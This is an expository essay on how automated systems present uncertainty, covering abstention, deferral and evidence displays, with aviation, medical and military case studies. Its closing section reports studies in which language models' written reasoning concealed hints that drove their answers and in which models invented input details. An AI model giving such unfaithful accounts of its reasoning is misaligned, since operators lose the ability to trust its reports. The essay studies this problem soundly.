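A fixed vocabulary reduces the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", that people interpret similarly enough to use in standard scales for medicine and intelligence work. One of the five is "possible", which is hard to reconcile with a range of 17% to 89%. A scale would therefore be safer with numbers printed beside the words. Hedges in a language model's free text have no such scale. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these hedges must be mapped to numbers before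 anyone can compare them across answers, and that they may reflect a learned style of writing.

### Alarm levels

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 as a compromise between a simple alarm and a number. An ordinary alarm sounds when the evidence passes one threshold. A likelihood alarm adds higher thresholds, so that weak evidence produces a warning and strong evidence produces a full alarm. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk built a four-level version for a simulated chemical plant. Its software checked whether the molecular weight of each container's contents was too high, as it was in 30 of every 100 containers.

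| Light | Message | Times shown per 100 containers | Share actually faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | too high | 16 | 88% |
| Amber | probably too high | 18 | 50% |
| Yellow | potentially too high | 34 | 18% |
| Green | ok | 32 | about 3% |

An ordinary alarm with the same lowest threshold would show red 68 times and be right 43% of the time. The likelihood alarm sorts the same 68 alerts into stronger and weaker ones without detecting any additional faults, and the participants who used it made fewer wrong decisions.

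Operators cannot see the thresholds that separate the levels. Wiczorek and colleagues observe that designers often set an alarm's threshold low so that it misses nothing. This reflects a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the operator may not share. Someone who needs 90% confidence before acting should not act even on red, but cannot tell this from the colour. Amber alerts are right half the time on average, but could include cases well above and well below an operator's own threshold.

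Printing the percentages beside the colours would help only while the share of faulty containers stayed the same. If that share were 3% instead of 30%, and the equipment distinguished good containers from faulty ones as well as before, a red light would be correct about 35% of the time.

### A trend over time

A display can also show whether the probability is rising or falling. A falling probability might have given the Patriot crew a reason to wait, if the computer was about to reclassify the Tornado, as the British board expected.

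Combining the error probabilities of successive readings is difficult. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) examines software that identifies a traffic sign from a series of images as a car approaches it. Suppose three images all yield "stop sign", with error probabilities of 20%, 10% and 30%. Multiplying them gives 0.6%, but this is valid only if the errors are independent, which they are not if a dirty lens spoils all three images. Taking the lowest figure, 10%, favours whichever estimate is overconfident. Taking the highest, 30%, is cautious but gains nothing from the extra images.

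Groß and colleagues instead estimated the error rate from earlier series, using features such as the number of images taken and the share that agreed. This improved the estimates. Their software also clears its record when the tracked sign changes. A trend needs that safeguard because a line joining readings from two objects can show a movement that neither made. Dotterway's reconstruction of the Vincennes shootdown includes a similar mix-up.

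### A short list of candidates

The machine can also give several answers in place of one. Conformal prediction is a method for building such a list so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps, which for the ECG software would run as follows:

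1. Collect 999 tracings that the developers did not use in training and whose correct diagnoses are known.
2. Run the software on each and note the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis. Subtract this from 1 to get a score, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

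If the software gives a 70% probability to a heart attack, 20% to inflammation and 10% to a normal heart, the list is "heart attack, inflammation". If it gives 96% to a heart attack, the list is just "heart attack".

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any place when all 1,000 scores are ranked. It therefore falls within the first 900 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the software's probabilities are poor, but the lists are then too long to be useful.

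The 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of calibration tracings. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that once developers have fixed one set of about 1,000 tracings, the actual rate is typically between 88% and 92%. The average can also hide a group of patients whose lists never contain the right answer. If that group is a tenth of all patients and everyone else's lists are always right, the overall rate is still 90%.

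Patriot's base rate makes this worse. Listing only "aircraft" for every object would have been right for 41,000 of 41,009 objects, or 99.98%, but would have missed every missile. Designers can avoid this failure by calibrating missiles and aircraft separately.

No method can remove the problem for every individual case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. Earlier proofs, which they review, show that without assumptions about the population, a method can guarantee a set chance of being right for each patient only if its ranges are infinitely wide on average. They prove that a weaker guarantee, of 95% for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients, requires ranges essentially as wide as those of a method that is right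 99.5% of the time overall.

Developers can still give a guarantee for groups they name in advance, such as patients with pacemakers, by calibrating on each group separately, but they need enough cases from each group. Under a formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a list guaranteed to include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time has to include every possible diagnosis if it is calibrated on fewer than nine cases.

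A bare list also leaves out how likely each entry is. "Heart attack, inflammation" looks the same whether the probabilities are 70% and 20% or 45% each. Both pairs add up to 90%, which is a setting the designer chose. When the only possible answers are missile and aircraft, listing both shows the crew that the system could not rule either out but gives them no probability to act on.

### When the inputs are wrong

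The main objection to graded confidence is that a system given the wrong inputs can report a high probability that is wrong, like the 98% for the misfiled tracing. Such a number may also discourage the paramedic from checking the name.

Losing an input can raise a model's confidence. In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed inputs from models that combine several, and found that confidence rose in a large share of cases. The models relied too heavily on different inputs in different cases, so reducing the weight of a single input would not have solved the problem. Penalizing these rises in confidence during training made them less common.

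Good calibration on familiar cases does not prevent these failures. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate a runway in camera images and estimate its error. The estimates were well calibrated on the test images, but the researchers warn that the network may be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. Conformal lists have the same weakness. In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) points out that once a sensor drops out, new cases differ from those used for calibration, so the guarantee no longer holds.

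Defenders of graded confidence reply that the number should cover the whole chain from sensor to answer, so checks on the input must feed into it. Let p be the model's probability if the tracing is sound, q the chance that the tracing is worthless, and b the base rate, which is all the paramedic has left to go on in that case. The probability to report is then

(1 − q) × p + q × b.

A system might be 98% confident in a finding about a patient if the tracing is theirs, but only 10% confident if it is someone else's. With a 5% chance of a mix-up, its overall confidence is 94%. If the name on the tracing does not match the patient's and the chance of a mix-up rises to 60%, its overall confidence falls to 45%.

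Engineers have built several versions of graded confidence. Groß and colleagues use a decision tree to sort cases by conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and assign each group its own error rate. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a confidence score that changes with live sensor readings of conditions such as fog and low light. Moayedikia's method calibrates separately for each combination of available inputs, so the list of candidates gets longer when an input is missing. It kept to its target rate for every combination in tests on one artificial problem and three real datasets. But each combination needs its own calibration cases, and the number of combinations rises from 15 with four inputs to 1,023 with ten.

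Those methods depend on detecting that an input is missing or poor. The landing system of Valentin and colleagues instead checks for a contradiction, using a technique from satellite navigation. The network marks the runway's corners in the image, and the software calculates the aircraft position that fits them best. The software then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and rejects the marks if they are too far off, given the network's estimated uncertainty.

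This catches errors that are inconsistent with one another but misses consistent ones, such as the military code that the Vincennes may have picked up from another aircraft. Catching that error would have required a separate check on the range gate, which a designer would have had to think of in advance.

Estimating q is also difficult because serious input faults are rare and leave little data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor, which check the operating conditions, whether the input is familiar, and how the model behaves. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitoring systems typically report only whether a limit has been violated. Someone still has to decide how much a violation should lower the reported probability, and a poor guess would make the combined figure look better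 founded than it is.

Even a correct combined figure loses information, because 45% could mean either that the tracing is ambiguous or that it probably belongs to someone else. Moayedikia's system therefore reports a separate score for each input, so the user can see which input is responsible for a long list. For the paramedic, "45%, name does not match" would be more useful than 45% alone.

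## The case for withholding an answer and handing over

Advocates of abstention argue that people in a hurry cannot easily ignore a weak answer once they have seen it, whatever percentage comes with it. If the name on an ECG does not match the patient, for example, a report of "heart attack, 45%" still suggests a diagnosis to the paramedic. These advocates would have the software withhold the diagnosis, say that it has done so, and leave the decision to the paramedic.

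The radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested suggest how large this effect can be. Suppose the very experienced ones would have rated 70% of mammograms correctly with no suggestion. If a suggestion is right with probability p, their measured accuracy after right and wrong suggestions gives an expected accuracy of

p × 82.3% + (1 − p) × 45.5%.

This exceeds 70% only when p is above about 67%, so a less reliable suggestion leaves operators worse off than no suggestion. The 70% is an assumption, and a low percentage beside a suggestion might make operators less likely to follow it. But by this calculation, an answer that is right more often than not can still do harm.

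### Chow's rule

As Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, recount, research on when a classifier should abstain goes back to 1970. C. K. Chow's rule from that year is still the standard starting point. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

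d < 1 − p, which means p < 1 − d.

With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%. At d = 0.1, the system should abstain when that probability is below 90%, and at d = 0.4, when it is below 60%. At d = 0.5 or more, it should never abstain, because even a coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5, which is no more than the loss from abstaining.

A system needs less information to follow this rule than to report a graded confidence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the system has to establish only that the probability is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. But errors near the threshold still matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best results when the estimated probabilities are wrong,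 and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A system that was overconfident only about missiles might need 97% to display "missile" but 90% to display "aircraft".

The basic rule also treats all errors alike. For the weapon in the earlier example, a false alarm was nine times as bad as a miss. Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 1/9 for a miss and 0.05 for a handover. If p is now the probability of a missile, the average penalty is 1 − p for the label "missile" and p/9 for "aircraft". Both exceed 0.05 when p is between 45% and 95%, so the system should hand over in that range. Pauker and Kassirer's doctor orders a test in a similar middle range.

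Someone has to choose these costs, and if a designer fixes them in advance, abstention has the same weakness as any other built-in threshold.

### The cost of abstaining rises as time runs out

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of abstaining that can differ from case to case. One reason for it to differ is the time left. Suppose an operator who has time to assess the situation is wrong 5% of the time, and one who runs out of time has to guess and is wrong 50% of the time. If F is the chance of finishing in time, then

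d = F × 0.05 + (1 − F) × 0.5.

The values of F in the table are invented. The last column compares a refusal with an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, and so an expected loss of 0.30.

| Seconds left | F | d | Abstain below | Effect of refusing at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 0.095 | about 90% | saves 0.205 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.32 | 68% | loses 0.02 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.50 | never | loses 0.20 |

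A refusal that is useful when the operator has 60 seconds left is harmful when only 10 remain. A system that abstains must therefore estimate the time left and lower the confidence it requires before answering as that time runs out.

F also depends on what else the operator can consult. If the Patriot computer had withheld its missile symbol from the crew that destroyed the Tornado, they would have had little other information to base a decision on.

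### Error against the share of cases answered

Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more cases unanswered. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this trade-off, which is to plot the error rate against the share of cases rejected. Engineers can equally plot error against coverage, the share of cases answered.

The three hypothetical ECG systems described earlier are equally accurate, but their curves differ. System B has a 30% error rate if it answers everything, and 10% if it answers only the 50 tracings on which it is most confident. System A's confidence never varies, so it can only answer all the tracings or none. System C reports 95% confidence when it is wrong and 99% when it is right, so withholding answers below 97% confidence would remove every error and leave 70 tracings answered.

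But Chow's rule would not find that threshold. At d = 0.1, it sets the threshold at 90%, so System C would answer every case, including the thirty it gets wrong. Chow's rule requires calibration as well as the discrimination needed for a good curve. Developers can avoid relying on calibration by measuring the error rate at each threshold on test cases and choosing a point on the curve, as long as the cases in use resemble the test cases.

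### Learning to defer

An error–coverage curve doesn't show what happens to the cases the system leaves unanswered. Learning to defer accounts for them by including the person's performance in the system's training. Developers collect cases for which they know both the correct answer and the person's answer. Training penalizes the system for its own errors on the cases it answers. On the cases it passes on, the penalty covers the person's errors plus an amount for the person's time. The best policy is to defer when the person's chance of being right, minus the time penalty, exceeds the system's. This is Chow's rule with a threshold, d, that varies from case to case.

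Suppose handing over carries a penalty of 5 percentage points. The software has an 85% chance of reading one tracing correctly, but a paramedic who can see a loose electrode has a 95% chance of making the right decision. The software should hand over, because the paramedic's chance is still higher after the penalty, at 90%. On an ambiguous tracing, the software has a 60% chance and the paramedic 55%, or 50% after the penalty, so the software should answer. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the software would wrongly answer in the first case and wrongly hand over in the second.

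*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested such a method on small photographs that people had labelled. The researchers divided the labels into three groups and added noise so that each group was reliable on only four of the ten categories. They also applied a small penalty for each consultation. The method sent images to the better-suited groups and achieved higher accuracy with a lower total penalty than the baseline.

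The researchers created these differences in skill themselves. A developer of ambulance software would need records of how well paramedics judge difficult tracings when they have only a minute, and few such records are likely to exist. A person's performance also changes with fatigue and workload. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose skill changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts who already have a backlog of cases.

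### What a refusal has to contain

If the screen is blank, the paramedic has to guess whether the software has found nothing wrong, is still working or has stopped without an answer. The software should instead state what it is withholding, why, which of its other outputs are still valid and who now has the task. For the mismatched tracing, it could show a message that takes a few seconds to read: "No diagnosis: name on tracing does not match patient. Finger-clip pulse still valid. Destination is your decision."

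The reason for withholding an answer matters because an ambiguous case and a faulty input need different remedies. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably separate the possible answers, from novelty rejection, where the case is too unlike the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken.

Whether a system can explain why it withheld an answer depends partly on how engineers built it. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a separate component that screens cases before they reach the model makes it clear why the system gave no prediction. When one model learns both to predict and to reject, nobody can separate the two effects. The combined design may perform better, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get refusals that operators can act on.

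Language models also refuse on policy grounds. For instance, a developer may have trained a model not to give drug doses, even though it could state the right one. This refusal and one for lack of competence might both read "I can't help with that", but the operator should respond to them differently, because only a refusal for lack of competence is evidence about the case or its inputs. After a policy refusal, the operator should go straight to another source.

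Confusing a policy refusal with a lack of competence can do harm. A paramedic who thinks the model is refusing because it lacks competence, when the reason is policy, may waste time rechecking electrodes that are working. One who makes the opposite mistake may reword the question until the model gives an unreliable answer that it should have withheld.

### Handovers on the road

Abstention relies on a person being able to take over, and driving researchers have measured how long that takes. In a car with conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a video but must resume control when the car requests it. The time budget is the interval between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit.

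*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It cites *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), an analysis of 520 results in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds but individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a time budget based on the average would leave some of them without enough time. Many experiments use a budget of 7 seconds. Two of the studies reviewed found this too short for drivers to grasp the situation or for most of them to take over in real conditions, and recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

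These times also make takeover look easier than it is. Researchers stop timing at the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees, when the driver may not yet understand what is happening. In one experiment, drivers with a 5-second time budget took over in 2.10 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds took 2.89. Hurried drivers react sooner but tend to drive worse afterwards. The time budgets that researchers recommended left an average of 6 seconds after takeover, more than twice the 2.65 seconds that takeover took.

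Drivers may dismiss a very early takeover request as a false alarm, so starting earlier is not always better. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this traffic and add a margin. Such predictions will be hard to make because findings on the effect of traffic conflict. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas an experiment in Liang and colleagues' review found slower ones. The meta-analysis also associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times, which supports announcing a handover clearly.

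A car can warn its driver ten seconds before it reaches a limit only if it can detect that limit ten seconds ahead. It may be able to do so for roadworks marked on a map, but it can give no warning before a sudden sensor failure.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators, the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain rested. The pilot at the controls raised the nose. Within a minute the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

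This takeover was fast by the measure used in driving research, since the pilot was moving the controls within seconds. The fault was also brief, as the ice did not make any of the three speed displays wrong for much more than a minute. A simulation of most of the first minute indicated that without pilot input the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

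The handover lacked most of what a usable refusal needs. The crew could tell that the autopilot had disconnected, but no message explained why, even though several of the aircraft's computers had detected the inconsistent speeds. The message "PROT LOST" implied that all the automatic protections against dangerous manoeuvres had gone, but one still worked. The captain had only implied that the less experienced co-pilot was in charge.

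A clearer message might not have been enough. The co-pilots noticed for themselves that they had lost their speed indications and said so, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. BEA also points to the shock of the disconnection and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. It recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning for such faults.

Later in the descent, the stall warning also stopped, with no notice to the crew that it was unavailable. The aircraft was still stalled, but the computers rejected readings from the sensors the warning depended on whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice the pilot then raised the nose, and the warning stopped. A display of "stall warning unavailable" would have shown the crew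 that the warning had stopped for lack of valid data, not because the danger had passed.

Most handovers of this kind ended safely. BEA studied thirteen other cases in which Airbus aircraft lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, although there was no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. Because known events had involved no serious deviations, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had regarded the risk as under control. But thirteen safe outcomes are weak evidence of that, because even if one in five such handovers ended in disaster, there would be a more than 5% chance of thirteen safe ones in a row.

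Responsibility for the crash is still in dispute. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*). Airbus is appealing and notes that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions (Airbus, 2026).

### Cases that are hard for people too

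A system that abstains when it is least sure may hand over the cases that people also find hardest. System B would withhold 50 tracings, 25 of which it would have misread. If a paramedic misreads only 10 of the 50, the total number of errors falls from 30 to 15. If the paramedic also misreads 25 because of the same ambiguity, the total stays at 30 and the handover has taken time without preventing any errors.

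The objection is strongest for inherently ambiguous cases. It is weaker when the person has information that the machine lacks, such as the patient's colour and account of the pain, or when the machine has stopped because of a broken sensor or an unfamiliar input that a person would recognise at once. Learning to defer can in principle separate these cases, because it compares how well the person and the machine do on each kind of case.

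Automation can also make the problem worse over time. If a machine handles all the routine cases, people get less practice, and d rises. The training that Flight 447's co-pilots received for unreliable airspeed did not include flying by hand at cruising altitude, and airline pilots rarely do this in normal service.

Sometimes the machine can hand over a safe holding action along with the task. In the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a memorised pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft stable while they look for the fault. A car can slow down while it waits for its driver to take over. Both actions give the person more time, which makes abstaining less risky.

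Some situations allow no holding action. An ambulance with a patient aboard, for example, has to drive somewhere. If the person also can do no better than guess, the case for withholding an answer largely disappears. Suppose the very experienced radiologists, working alone, would rate only 50% of a set of difficult mammograms correctly, and suggestions affected them as before. They would then gain from any suggestion with more than a 12% chance of being right.

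## The case for showing the evidence and what is missing

When an AI system withholds its answer, the operator who takes over may have little information. Advocates of evidence displays want the system to show what it has measured and what it has failed to measure, whether or not it also gives an answer. They argue that this would let operators see why a classification might be wrong and correct it, when a low score alone would let them do little except distrust it.

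Suppose friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by ten to one among the unidentified objects on a radar screen. One object's flight path is six times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft. The object has also not replied to IFF, and silence is 16 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft that the battery has interrogated in every mode. If the two clues are independent, the odds of a missile are

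1/10 × 6 × 16, or 9.6 to 1 (91%).

That is just above the 90% threshold used earlier for a weapon. But if the battery has interrogated the object in only one mode, more friendly aircraft would stay silent, and the last factor might be 3 instead of 16. The odds would then be 1.8 to 1 (64%). An operator can make this correction only if they can see the factors, because they cannot tell from "91%" alone how much of it came from the missing reply.

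The machine should make this correction itself whenever its data include the relevant fact. But sometimes only the operator knows that fact, perhaps from a radio call about a jet returning to base with a failed transponder.

### From the Vincennes to a new display

The US Navy spent much of the 1990s developing a display of this kind. Its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), grew out of two opposite mistakes. The captain of the Stark did not fire on an aircraft that then attacked his ship, and the captain of the Vincennes fired on an airliner. A display that only made crews more cautious about firing would have made a mistake like the Stark's more likely.

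The researchers began by watching crews use existing equipment. Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, describe the simulator, which linked six workstations copied from the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, counted 148 errors in pilot sessions with ten teams. In the largest group, 33 errors, a team lost track of the overall situation. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant an aircraft already declared hostile. Dotterway had proposed that a similar confusion occurred aboard the Vincennes, and these sessions make his reconstruction more believable, although they cannot confirm it.

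*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a later baseline test of six pairs of officers. Each pair had a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors. The paper reports an average of 14 tactically significant errors, meaning ones that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment. The officers took only about half the actions their rules of engagement required. The researchers blamed limited memory and attention more than poor judgement. For instance, to notice that an aircraft was descending, an officer had to remember the earlier altitudes of several aircraft at once.

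### Matching patterns and building explanations

Older decision aids were based on the idea that a good decision-maker lists the options, weights the criteria and picks the option with the highest total. TADMUS drew instead on "naturalistic" research into how experienced people decide under pressure. In this account, an officer usually recognises a situation as similar to a familiar one, which brings a suitable response to mind. When the facts are incomplete or contradictory, the officer builds a story to explain them, as psychologists had found jurors do with trial evidence.

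An analysis of 14 real incidents involving Aegis crews, summarised by Hutchins and colleagues, supports this. It identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was happening. The analysts attributed 87% of these judgements to pattern matching and 13% to story building. The other 80 decisions were choices of action, and officers compared several options in only 5% of them. The analysts had to infer these mental processes from accounts of what people did, so the percentages are less precise than they appear.

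The same analysis gives a good reason to show evidence. Officers meant only 20 of the 80 actions to be final. They took the other 60 to get more information, manage their resources or put the ship in a better position. A probability is most useful for the final choice, but for the other actions it helps more to know which fact is in doubt and how to check it.

### The display

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes the six-module prototype that crews tested. The modules in the top half of the screen supported quick decisions about one aircraft. The bottom half had two modules for closer analysis and a list of every aircraft that needed attention.

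| Module | What it showed | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Labelled current data for one aircraft, with the system's rating of threat or non-threat | Hard-to-read columns of figures |
| Track history | A plot of the aircraft's altitude and range over time, with the reach of both sides' weapons | Remembering a climb as a descent |
| Response manager | Bars marking the earliest and latest useful time for each planned action | Forgetting a warning or a defensive step |
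| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against each hypothesis, and the assumptions it required | Holding on to a first impression |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares for features that fitted a typical threat, did not fit or were unknown | Judging from one or two features |
| Track priority list and alerts | The most important aircraft, with the latest alert and next action for each | Overlooking a new threat |

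The basis for assessment module came closest to what advocates of evidence displays want. When an officer was considering whether an aircraft was a threat, the module listed the data for and against that view and the assumptions needed to accept it. The officer could then see the same data arranged around the hypothesis that the aircraft was harmless. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, give the example of having to assume that an aircraft is carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption listed, a commander might think of sending a friendly aircraft to look.

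The module also showed which data were missing. Hutchins and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Army intelligence analysts were less inclined to favour evidence for their existing view when a display marked what was uncertain about enemy units' positions.

On the Vincennes, the altitude plot would have shown the airliner climbing. The second version of the prototype added an arrow for the altitude trend, much as Crowe had asked. The evidence module would have helped less with the other error, the attribution of a military code to the airliner, because it would have listed the code as evidence of a threat. The entry would have needed to include the code's origin to expose the mistake, for example "Mode II reply, range gate over Bandar Abbas, not on this track".

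### Eight crews in a simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, focusing on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping scenarios set near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft. The teams used the prototype alongside their usual displays in two scenarios and the usual displays alone in the other two, and the researchers varied the order. Comparing each team with itself reduces the effect of differences in skill between teams, which matters with only eight of them.

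At set times, the researchers asked the officers which aircraft concerned them most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario. The difference was no longer clear by the late stage, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the prototype, but they issued about as many warnings as they did without it.

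Crews also talked less when they had the prototype, mainly because they no longer had to ask one another for basic data. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear up confusion, and fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or identity when the prototype was available. Questions about which aircraft an order referred to rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. Crews need to ask such questions if someone has confused two track numbers.

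The results support the prototype as a whole much more strongly than the evidence module, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately. Officers mostly used the top half of the screen. They said the evidence module helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. But these were opinions, and the performance measures concerned spotting and responding to threats. A display that merely made crews more alert could have produced similar gains.

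Later work did not settle the matter. In *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, Schmorrow (1998) tested the second version on 12 naval officers who had not been trained to use it. Only half correctly identified the potential threats, and most at first mistook the altitude plot for a list of the ship's weapons. The officers liked the system, but it missed its targets for task completion and ease of use. Training would probably have helped, and the six components tested did not include the evidence module. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith described the plan for the programme's last experiment, which would compare eight crews given both the display and special training with eight given neither. That comparison could show whether the display and training worked in combination, but not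 how much the evidence module contributed.

### What officers do with a conflict

The module's designers hoped that officers who saw contrary evidence would reconsider, but follow-up research only partly supports this. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher found that experienced officers drew on 18 kinds of cue but typically used between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were its origin, IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a civil air route and radar emissions. The two errors on the Vincennes concerned IFF and altitude, which are both among these six.

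Officers formed an initial idea of what an aircraft was and checked the cues against it. There was no sign that they abandoned that idea when a cue conflicted with it, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation that reconciled the two. Yet a conflict in one of the six main cues was likely to change how threatening they thought the aircraft was. Contrary evidence therefore has some effect even when people keep their first interpretation, but a single false cue can also have a large effect.

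Liebhaber and Feher proposed a new version of the module in 2002. It lists the cues in order of importance, with a bar beside each one showing how much it raises or lowers the threat rating. An officer who knew that one cue was faulty could see roughly how much to discount, as in the calculation with the missing IFF reply. The overall rating is given as high, medium or low rather than as a number, because officers distrusted a number for something so subjective. A history of track numbers would show when the system had given one aircraft more than one track number. The researchers had not yet tested the design for usability.

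### The Tornado's one minute

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and had about a minute to act. A display could have shown them this:

> Anti-radiation missile: broad criteria, not specific to Iraq. No reply in Mode 4. Mode 1 not checked: codes not loaded.

Reading these 20 words takes five seconds at four words a second. The classification criteria were in the software, the equipment had registered that no reply came, and a simple check could have shown that there were no Mode 1 codes. Someone would still have had to design the display to combine these facts, and to mark in advance which classes were broad.

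The wording matters because "No IFF reply" would also have been true but would have hidden the missing codes. The message should also appear next to the missile symbol when the crew might rely on that symbol. The crew could easily overlook a notice about missing codes that had been on another screen all night.

The display could not have shown that the object was a Tornado, that the aircraft's own IFF had probably lost power, or that the computer would reclassify the track if the crew waited. The message gave no direct evidence that the object was friendly, and the rules would still have allowed the crew to fire.

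It would, however, have given them a reason to use some of the remaining 55 seconds to radio the neighbouring battery and ask whether any friendly aircraft were returning. It is unknown whether an answer would have come in time, and if the object had been a real missile, asking might have got them killed. They could have seen the doubt just as quickly from a probability of 64%, but they would not have known from it what to ask.

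### When a model supplies its own reasons

The actual reason for Patriot's symbol was "matched broad criteria", but a learned model has no written criteria to display. A language model can write a fluent explanation that leaves out what produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the factors that determined the output.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note attributing an answer to a professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer,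 so an operator could not treat detail as a sign of honesty.

Much newer models have replaced those two, and the rates may be different now. But the more recent models that Javadov and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how much their answers depended on a missing input, so an operator could not rely on such a model's claim that a missing IFF reply made no difference. If a model invented details of an input it never received, as in the tests by Asadi and colleagues, those details would look like observations in an evidence panel.

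Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some advice came with a heat map of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model, which could have helped them notice the bias. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the maps, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

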